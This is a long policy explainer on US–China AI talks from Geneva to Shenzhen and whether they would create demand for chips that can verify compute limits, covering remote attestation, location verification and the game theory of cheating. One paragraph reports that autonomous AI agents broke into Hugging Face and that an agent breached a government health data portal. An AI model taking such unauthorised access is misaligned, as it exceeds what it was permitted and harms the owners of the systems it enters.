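# Would US–China AI talks create demand for AI chips that can verify a treaty?

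## What the two governments have agreed on AI, and what a chip can report

Large AI systems run on specialised chips, and American companies design the leading ones. The US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. China buys the chips that Washington licenses and is building its own. The two governments have also held occasional talks on the dangers of AI since 2024. These have so far produced a few statements of principle and a promise to warn each other of serious incidents. The two countries have not agreed to limit how much AI computing they do.

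Such limits raise a familiar arms control problem, because each side must be able to check that the other is complying. Satellites can spot missile silos, but they can't easily distinguish a data centre training a dangerous model from one streaming films. Some proposals would therefore have the chips produce evidence of how their owners use them. Only some of the hardware for this exists, and a government would probably have to require or pay for it, including the parts that already exist. People disagree about whether diplomacy between Washington and Beijing would lead a government to do so, and the answer depends first on what the two have agreed.

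### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to such talks the previous November. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. The two sides issued separate summaries and no joint text. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to US restrictions on their AI industry, so export controls were part of the AI talks from the first session.

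Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and went further. They affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and Beijing made the same point in its own summary. Both governments have put this commitment in writing, but it covers only that decision. The leaders also called for prudence in military AI generally, without saying what that would rule out. The Lima wording does not limit the building or training of AI systems.

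President Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 appears from later accounts to have added less to this record. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) attributes several trade initiatives to the year's first two summits, including a "Board of Trade" to settle tariff cuts, but attributes the AI alert system only to the second, in September. The May meeting may still have helped lead to the AI talks. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong said that consensus between the two heads of state had guided the trade talks at which an AI dialogue began.

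Those trade talks took place in New York on 20 September, according to a report by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng led for China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led for the United States. China's Commerce Ministry described the AI portion as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva, but through diplomats and security officials rather than trade negotiators.

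Trump and Xi then met in Washington for three days, and by 26 September both governments had published statements. China's was one page long and light on detail, the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It contained two items on AI, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to create a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The dialogue's next session was due in November. Separately from the AI channel, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

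The White House used a different term for AI when it described the same outcomes. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". Super intelligence is the Trump administration's official term for advanced AI, and the White House said that the two sides had agreed to adopt it, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry wrote "AI" throughout the passages above. The discrepancy is minor in itself, but a treaty restricting a technology would need both parties to define it in the same words.

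Both September items concern procedure. The governments will meet to exchange views, and they will warn each other of serious incidents, but they did not define what counts as one. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to disclose. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

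Specialists told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, how they thought the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the most likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent (a program that carries out tasks online with little supervision) gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. In July nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo said each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on incidents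 that did grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that forced a hospital to close.

Even in September, it was uncertain how much further either leader wanted to go. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to China's readout of the White House talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the technology's misuse and abuse. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

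Expectations for the next meeting were modest. Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again to curb Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips in data centres abroad. According to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report published by Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule. Bessent's department was therefore leading the AI talks with China and drafting restrictions on China's access to chips in the same month. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected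 to the rule.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology always remains under human control, according to the state news agency's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A day later, Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This understanding is known from Bessent's account, and VOA reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks.

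Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the Shenzhen understanding unclear. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target. In the same interview he also spoke of "major military actions", and of launching no "major military operation" without a human being involved, which would exclude most individual uses of force. Even on the narrower reading, the understanding covers much more than the nuclear commitment made in Lima. It is also much less firmly established, because Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described it on television and neither government has published a text that officials could consult later. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

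Trump's remarks that month leave his administration's position on AI regulation unclear. Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, but VOA quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

The September statements promised a session of the dialogue in November. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade consultations. That report is the only source for the date, and no source found so far confirms that the session took place or reports a result. The leaders have another opportunity in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where observers expect the fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year.

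### What a chip can report

None of the commitments made between Geneva and Shenzhen restricts chips or the calculations run on them. A few terms are needed to explain what hardware would have to do under an agreement that did.

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 from the US or Huawei's Ascend series from China. In November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, a more capable relative of the H100. Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s as they tried to build their own supply. An agreement on chips would therefore have to cover chips from two rival industries.

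Compute is the quantity of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Engineers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. For a training run it is the product of four numbers:

compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the numerical precision commonly used for training. Ten thousand of them, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on such a total, or on the amount of compute that a party may hold. Anyone checking a limit on training runs needs sound estimates of the number of chips, their maximum speed, the percentage of that speed they achieved and how long they ran. The number of chips is hard to verify because a party that meant to cheat would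 leave some out of its declaration.

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Much of this could happen outside the chip, through inspectors, cameras, power meters or devices on network cables, and is usually called off-chip verification. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a security feature in the chip or attached to it that reports or restricts how or where someone uses the chip. One example is location verification, which establishes roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its signed replies to a trusted server. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require location verification on exported AI chips.

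For an agreement about compute, the more important mechanism is remote attestation, a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it is running. In a typical design, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key that never leaves it, and publicly certifies the matching key that outsiders use to check signatures. When the chip starts up, a protected part of it computes a fingerprint of the basic software it has loaded. The verifier then sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns that number and the fingerprint, signed with its secret key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. Because the random number changes each time, an owner cannot record a valid response and replay it later.

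Attestation is ordinary commercial technology. Nvidia offers it on the H100 so that a company renting computers from a cloud provider can confirm that it is dealing with a genuine chip in a secure state before it hands over confidential data. The customer is checking one machine, and the provider has every reason to let it respond. A treaty inspector has a harder problem, because the signed reply establishes only which chip sent it and what software was loaded. It does not include the amount of calculation done unless the approved software also keeps a count and adds it to the signed message. A chip that nobody connects to the verifier sends no reply, so even a thousand genuine replies do not show how many other chips are running elsewhere. Attestation could help establish the running time and the share of speed achieved, but inspectors would need an independent way to find unconnected chips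 before they could establish the total number.

It also depends on who has the chip's secret key. An owner who extracted the key could sign false statements with it, and so could a manufacturer that had kept a copy. Commercial customers trust Nvidia not to do this, but in an agreement between governments, the manufacturer is a company under the jurisdiction of one of the parties.

Remote disablement, which the press often calls a kill switch, means switching a chip off or limiting what it can do from a distance. One way to build it is with an expiring licence. The chip runs at full speed only while it holds a recent signed permission, and slows or stops if the issuer declines to renew it. Engineers can build an attestation system, which only reports, without this power. But both depend on secure keys and protected software inside the chip, and a foreign buyer may find it hard to confirm that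 the seller has installed only the reporting function.

Most public argument about such features has concerned export enforcement, in which one government tries to keep controlled chips from buyers it has barred. Washington sets the rules and polices foreign buyers, whose consent matters only to the extent that they can buy elsewhere. Under a treaty, each government would both inspect the other and be inspected. Each would need assurance that the other's chips report truthfully and, equally, that the devices on its own chips do not leak its secrets.

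### From talks to hardware

For diplomacy to change what manufacturers put into chips, four things have to follow one from another:

1. A diplomatic opening leads to a specific obligation, such as a ceiling on the compute used in any one training run.
2. The obligation needs checking, because neither side will take the other's word for it.
3. The check needs a device, because inspectors, satellites and ordinary intelligence cannot do the job alone.
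4. A government mandates the device or pays for it.

Talks could fail to create demand for verification chips at any of several steps. The two governments may talk for years and agree only to keep talking. They may accept an obligation and be content not to verify it, as they did in Lima. Power meters and site visits may be enough to enforce a limit on compute without new chips. Or engineers may show that a device would work, but find that no ministry will fund it and no manufacturer will add it unless asked.

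Each step depends on the one before, so modest doubts compound, and someone can be fairly hopeful about US–China diplomacy yet still doubt that it will change any hardware. If each of the four steps had an even chance once the previous one had succeeded, the whole chain would have a one in sixteen chance, or about 6 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, and people who know the subject would assign very different ones.

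By the end of November 2026 the two governments had an opening but had not completed the first step. A dialogue "to exchange views" obliges them only to attend. The incident channel comes closer to a real duty, but they have not published the definition officials would need to determine when that duty applies.

Governments can also reach the last step without going through the others. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that draws political attention to a problem and makes new policy easier to pass. Two events that year were candidates. OpenAI's runaway agents drew attention to the behaviour of AI systems, a concern the two countries share. The other was a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November after confirming a relationship with a woman under US investigation for possible chip smuggling. The scandal drew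 attention to where American chips end up, an issue on which the two governments are adversaries. A legislature alarmed by smuggling can require a tracking feature on exported chips without a treaty or China's agreement.

The first question in dispute is therefore whether any demand for verification hardware will come from talks or from something else. If it came from efforts to stop smuggling, chips would carry devices that one government had ordered to catch the other's buyers. The second question is whether negotiators could accept those devices as a source of evidence between equals.

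## The case for building verification hardware before a treaty exists

Some researchers want governments to start developing verification-ready hardware now, before negotiators ask for it. This would be AI chips or data-centre equipment with built-in features for checking compliance with a later agreement. They reason that rival states will not accept limits they cannot check, and that such states' willingness to negotiate limits seldom lasts long. A new chip feature takes years to design and longer to reach most of the chips in use. If the researchers are right, a government that starts work only when its diplomats need a device will not have one ready before the opportunity passes.

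In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that verification widens a government's choices and that "investments in verification today can shape the political possibilities of tomorrow". They estimate that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing checkable. The estimate uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread one training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

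### Why rivals need to see each other comply

The argument rests on the prisoner's dilemma. Two countries would both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each would do best by racing while the other held back, so without some assurance of the other's restraint, both race. Companies are in a similar position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among American developers that progress may soon have to slow and that no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind.

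Harack and colleagues point out that players who meet repeatedly can escape the dilemma, provided that each can detect the other's cheating and respond to it. The speed of detection matters a great deal. Suppose that a country gains R a year while both sides keep to a limit, P a year while both race, and T a year while it cheats and the other still complies. The other side notices after t years, and from then on both race. If each country values next year's results at a fraction δ of this year's, cheating does not pay as long as

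δ<sup>t</sup> ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Suppose a government values a year of mutual compliance at 3 (R), a year in which both sides defect at 1 (P), and a year of undetected cheating at 5 (T), with an annual discount factor (δ) of 0.8. Detection within about three years is then enough to deter cheating. If T rises to 15, as it might for a government that expected a lead in AI to be decisive, the deadline falls to about eight months. If the other side never detects the cheating, cheating is always the better choice. These values are arbitrary, but in general, the more a government would gain from cheating, the sooner inspectors must be able to detect it.

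Some American officials talk as if winning the AI race would bring a very large advantage. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026), an opinion article in The New Indian Express, quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Harack and colleagues expect such beliefs to increase the political need for reliable verification. The opinion article concludes from a formal model of the race that a larger advantage for the winner narrows the range of agreements either side could rationally sign. These views can both be true, because better verification tools help only while they can detect cheating fast enough to deter it.

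Arms control history offers some support for preparing early. According to Harack and colleagues, states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verifying it, which took decades. New ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the options for arms control and eventually made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Verification did not have to be perfect, and US Secretary of State George Shultz testified in 1988 that "absolute, 100 percent verification" did not exist but that the treaty's successive layers of checks were sufficient. Where instruments were missing, governments sometimes agreed to narrower limits. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance.

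States have also made arms control agreements without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Harack and colleagues think that governments would worry more about secret violations of an AI agreement because of AI's potential strategic value. The precedents are good evidence that a lack of verification can block or narrow an agreement, but weaker evidence that having the means to verify leads to one, because in the chemical, missile and test-ban cases governments were already negotiating while specialists worked on the technical problem.

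### Slow chips and short openings

A change to a chip's design affects only chips that haven't been made yet. Harack and colleagues estimate that even after engineers had designed a new on-chip mechanism and governments had accepted it, chips with the mechanism would take several more years to make up a meaningful share of all AI compute. Nvidia and Huawei might both have to take part. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief that gives the views of independent scientists, not the UN, likewise puts the time needed for sophisticated on-chip verification at "a few years".

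The agreement between these two documents is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Ben Harack, Robert Trager and two of their co-authors took part in the expert roundtable that informed the Board's brief. The participants also disagreed widely about hardware that one state could use to check another. Optimists thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists thought it was impossible.

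The case for early investment follows more from the Board's timescale than from its advice. The Board did not explicitly urge governments to spend early. It suggested an incremental approach, beginning with developers' own reports and with cryptographic audit trails, records that a developer would find hard to falsify later. But it did find hardware particularly attractive for rivals who cannot find a third party that both trust, since a device could confirm facts about a training run without exposing the developer's secrets.

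That case is also stronger for new chip features than for off-chip devices, such as monitors on network cables. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy off-chip devices after as little as several months of focused work. A government that waited for a treaty before ordering network monitors might therefore lose only months, whereas waiting to order new chip features would lose years. Harack and colleagues caution that nobody has yet established how difficult or expensive it would be to deploy such a system at scale. Their scheme also relies on a data centre that the parties would build and secure together.

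Much of the early work they recommend requires neither chip design nor an agreement with China. They want governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could later visit without seeing secrets unrelated to AI. They propose open projects to develop verification tools that any country could examine, and rewards for people who find flaws in those tools. They also want governments to improve their tracking of AI chips and the machines that make them.

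It is harder to estimate how long a political opening will last than how long a chip will take to develop, but US–China relations give some reason to expect short openings. After the Geneva talks in May 2024, more than two years passed before the two governments opened another AI dialogue, under a different American president. An engineering programme that began at the time of the Geneva talks and depended on continued diplomatic interest might well have stopped before the next dialogue opened.

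### What AI developers asked for in 2026

The argument gained a larger audience on 28 July 2026, when employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Its 1,134 initial signatories included chief executives and chief scientists (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, 2026). The letter's premise resembles the case for readiness. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026) and warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress across the industry (Fortune, 2026).

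The Next Web reported that the signatories asked the US government to back international work on the missing tools, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier". They were concerned about automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They did not mention verification or chips in the request. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), read it as a call to prepare mechanisms for later coordination without changing the pace now. Technical tools for pacing could include verification hardware, and an international arrangement would probably need some way to check compliance. But a government could fund other work instead and still say it had done what the signatories asked.

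Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is more explicit about verification, though he relies mostly on people to do it. The September essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set out three steps. First, every leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as its employees. He called this "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments" and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". In summarizing this last step, he does not choose a verification method.

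Embedded evaluators would address a different problem from the one treaty negotiators face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. An American evaluator's report on an American company might satisfy Washington, but Beijing would need its own reasons to believe it. Harack and colleagues think governments could set up human inspections comparatively quickly, and that these would be useful alongside other methods but not secure or reliable enough to support an agreement on their own.

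According to the New Indian Express, Amodei describes four levels of coordination with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which he models on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between Washington and Moscow. The newspaper objects that satellites could count the missiles SALT limited, whereas limiting the rate of self-improvement would need "a speedometer nobody has built". Supporters of early hardware work could use the same point to argue for funding it.

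In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation under five headings: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. None of the five is about hardware. Amodei restated the international step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so he would have Washington negotiate with China while restricting its access to chips.

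The most specific requests came from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that published a response to the employees' letter in August 2026. It found the letter's request broad enough to cover many possible policies and offered 23 of its own. Several are direct proposals to build the means of verification:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would lead a consortium with industry to prototype and deploy verification technology.
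- The consortium would set up hardware testbeds and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.
- The centre would run prize competitions with philanthropic money, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation would fund research programmes.
- Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor other countries' AI compute without their cooperation.

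The Institute also wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to "prepare verification measures". That would give the dialogue something close to a technical work programme. Neither government has said it has adopted the idea.

### Starting from export controls or from mutual trust

People who want the hardware early disagree about how to get it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a Center for a New American Security report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, starts with technology that manufacturers already sell. Apple uses security features on its chips to keep unauthorised software off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that chips in its data centres are sound. The report proposes strengthening such features on AI chips so that they can withstand tampering by a determined owner. Export controls would be an early use, and the same features could later help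 governments check compliance with international agreements.

A practical advantage of this approach is that Washington already wants such hardware to help enforce its export controls, while no government has yet signed a treaty that would need it. The Chip Security Act would turn that interest into law. As Senator Tom Cotton introduced it, the bill would go beyond location verification and direct the Commerce Department to study other features, including ways to verify what work a chip is doing, which is much closer to what a compute limit requires. However, Cotton presented the bill as a measure against smuggling, and others have inferred that it would be useful for a treaty.

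The inference is reasonable as far as the engineering goes. Chips that prove their location and chips that report their workload both need a protected secret key, trustworthy basic software and some resistance to tampering. Wide use for export enforcement would show manufacturers where these protections fail, since smugglers would have a strong incentive to attack them. Officials would learn how to manage keys and replies for very large numbers of chips.

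*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Aarne and James Petrie, starts instead from what rival states would need to trust a device. The proposed hardware pairs an AI chip with a separate processor that monitors the chip, inside an enclosure that protects both against tampering. The design would be open so that each government's engineers could examine it. Under a verification agreement, the processor would provide evidence of compliance, and governments would decide how to respond. The paper also covers agreements in which the processor would enforce common rules automatically and accept new rules only with the required cryptographic signatures.

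Aarne helped write both of these reports and the Oxford report. The reports differ on how much of an export control system would still be useful once the parties had to treat each other as equals. A tracking requirement on American exports would not cover chips inside the United States or those that Huawei makes. It would probably also leave an American company in control of the keys and software updates. A treaty would need to cover chips on both sides and divide that control in a way both accepted.

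It may also be too late to earn a rival's trust once the chips exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks several countries would have to audit the hardware and software before rivals could be confident there were no "backdoors". Harack and colleagues say that nobody can feasibly verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and that techniques that might reveal it would destroy the chip. They therefore see more promise in off-chip devices, which the parties could inspect closely or make jointly using older production methods. China has already objected to tracking features on American chips.

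Export enforcement therefore looks like the faster way to get some hardware built, but a rival seems more likely to accept hardware designed for mutual trust. Export enforcement may mostly contribute engineering experience and tested components to those designs, rather than finished devices. A government that wanted both could fund them separately. The Institute for Progress proposes something like this, recommending both tighter chip controls and a verification consortium.

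### Capability without political will

The main objection to building early is that a government can have an excellent inspection device and still not want an agreement. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their optimistic predictions depend on political will, and that without it AI computations "will remain largely unverifiable". The hardware might go unused for a decade, and by then new kinds of chip could have made it obsolete.

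Supporters of early work reply that a lack of verification can block an agreement that leaders want, even though verification does not make them want one. That lack may also affect what leaders try to achieve, because a president whose advisers say that nobody could check a limit has little reason to propose one. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), a summary of the Institute for Progress proposals, that without preparation now, their preferred way of pacing AI "will be impossible to implement".

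They also test whether a proposal would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers never arrive. Verification hardware can partly pass this test. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the technology overlaps significantly with what companies need to protect advanced models from physical attack and hacking. A company might therefore pay for some of it without any interest in arms control.

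A rough calculation shows why this reply is attractive. Suppose that development costs $50 million, which is within the optimistic range that the Board reported, and that there is a one in twenty chance that a serious negotiation takes place and succeeds only because the hardware is ready. The spending is then worthwhile if the agreement is worth more than $1 billion, which is small compared with the damage its supporters hope to prevent. But the calculation assumes that the device can be made to work, which the pessimists at the Board's roundtable denied, and it omits the cost of installing it on the world's chips. It therefore justifies research and prototypes much more easily than a requirement that manufacturers add a feature to every chip.

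If verification chips take as long to develop as supporters of building early say, chips that negotiators order during US–China talks will arrive too late for the agreement they are negotiating. Someone else, such as an export control agency, a company protecting its models or a philanthropist, would have to pay for the work earlier and for other reasons. Talks could still persuade one of these funders to invest, but only if the funder believed that a dialogue "to exchange views" could realistically lead to limits that someone would need to check.

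## The case against expecting talks to produce it

Anyone who funds verification hardware because of the US–China dialogue is betting that the dialogue will lead to limits on AI. Doubters have several largely independent reasons to think this a poor bet. Washington and Beijing may not want limits. If they do want to cooperate, they can do much of the useful work without new chips. And if they ever needed a device, the one available might be a tracker that Washington had mandated to keep chips away from Chinese buyers.

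### Neither government has asked for limits

On 14 September 2026, shortly after Amodei's essay on pacing appeared, both governments responded to the warnings from American AI companies. Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that only China was happy about it, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* also quotes blunter language from two state newspapers. China Daily described a "coordinated play" by American executives to preserve US dominance, and Global Times described a "Cold War playbook".

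Trump repeated his position on 26 September, as Xi returned home from Washington, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to The Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "I'm not looking to open it up." That last remark may be the bigger obstacle to verification, because a president could decide to slow AI development and still refuse to allow Chinese inspectors, or a device that China trusted, into an American data centre.

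Bessent took a similar position that month. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI*. In a more conciliatory speech on 10 November, he spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", The Straits Times reported. But he proposed no restrictions on what either country could develop.

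The case for early hardware assumes that both sides would prefer mutual restraint if they could be sure of it. Bessent's remark fits that assumption, since he gave China's behaviour as the reason America could not pause. Trump's remark does not fit it, because he wanted to keep a lead, and proof that China had slowed down would be no reason for him to give it up.

Verification can help only if a government prefers mutual restraint to a race. A government that values a year of mutual restraint at 3 and a year of racing at 1 has something to lose if inspectors catch it cheating and the race resumes. If it expects to win and values a year of racing at 4, it would rather race than comply, even if inspectors caught every violation immediately. Game theorists call the situation deadlock when both sides prefer to race, and better verification technology would not change either side's preference.

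China has its own reasons to prefer racing. The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that Chinese developers are closing the gap in advanced models and that China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. If China agreed to slow down now, it would be limiting its AI development just as those advantages begin to matter.

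The form of the limit would matter too. Imagine that the largest American training run uses 10 units of compute and the largest Chinese run uses 3. Freezing both countries at those levels would preserve the American lead. A common ceiling of 5 would force the United States to halve its largest run while leaving China room to grow. Negotiators could look for something in between, but if each government thinks its position will improve with time, each will expect to get a better deal by waiting.

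### How firm those refusals are

Official statements before a negotiation are imperfect evidence of what a government would accept during one. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed by The Indian Express, reads Guo's reply as a response to the Americans' framing of the issue, not as a position on any particular way of pacing AI. Beijing has not said publicly how it would respond to pacing without the export controls that Amodei attached to it. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, interprets the Chinese position more broadly. She told CBS News that Beijing sees the idea of slowing down as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

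Chinese official language about the danger has become stronger since. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. In September Kyle Chan, quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, had argued that China's leaders did not regard AI as an existential threat. Chinese companies, he said, had limited computing power and thought self-improving AI was a long way off. The *Qiushi* article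 is some evidence that this view is changing, at least among people who write for the Party.

Judging by his words, Trump's own position moved further. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that he rejected "globalist regulation" at the APEC meeting on 19 November. The next day, he said of super intelligence that "it may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". The two remarks may be compatible, since Trump may not consider an arrangement between two presidents "globalist". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

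This is the best recent evidence against the doubters, but it is thin. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. "Guardrails" could mean a limit on training runs, but it could equally mean a promise to keep humans in charge of weapons, which the two presidents had already discussed.

Others had warned against ruling out a change of course well before that remark. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) appeared on the day of the September rebuffs, and its title continues, "Don't count them out either." The think tank observed that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) suggested that an "AI deal" with China could define the legacy of Trump, who had vowed to be a peacemaker. If Trump wants a deal for its own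 sake, he may be less attached to a technological lead than his rhetoric implies, but he may also be satisfied with a deal without verification.

Samm Sacks, a fellow at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press, as The Week reported, that Trump and Xi "just need to create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. On that view, a slowdown could begin without a full agreement on rules. But political space would not by itself create demand for verification chips, because a company that slows down because its own government has become more worried has no foreign inspector to satisfy.

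### What governments can do without new chips

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the US–China relationship can accommodate. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. VOA reported that he still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. He spoke before the Shenzhen meeting, which went slightly beyond the September results if Bessent and Trump described it accurately.

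Several proposals for the dialogue would keep it roughly within those bounds. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute in Beijing, has proposed a shared vocabulary for AI risks and a set of response levels instead of fixed red lines, which raise the question of whether the other side has crossed them. Each government could use the shared scale to classify an event and choose its own response, and they could still understand each other in a crisis.

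Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* sets out a more detailed version of this. Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China and drafted the proposal with OpenAI's Astra model, wants senior officials to meet quarterly in a neutral country, with working groups continuing between meetings. They would develop common terms and ways of measuring risk, notify each other of incidents, and discuss dangers such as AI in nuclear command systems. He describes the dialogue as risk reduction, not a comprehensive negotiation on AI governance, and doubts that the politics will allow even these limited talks.

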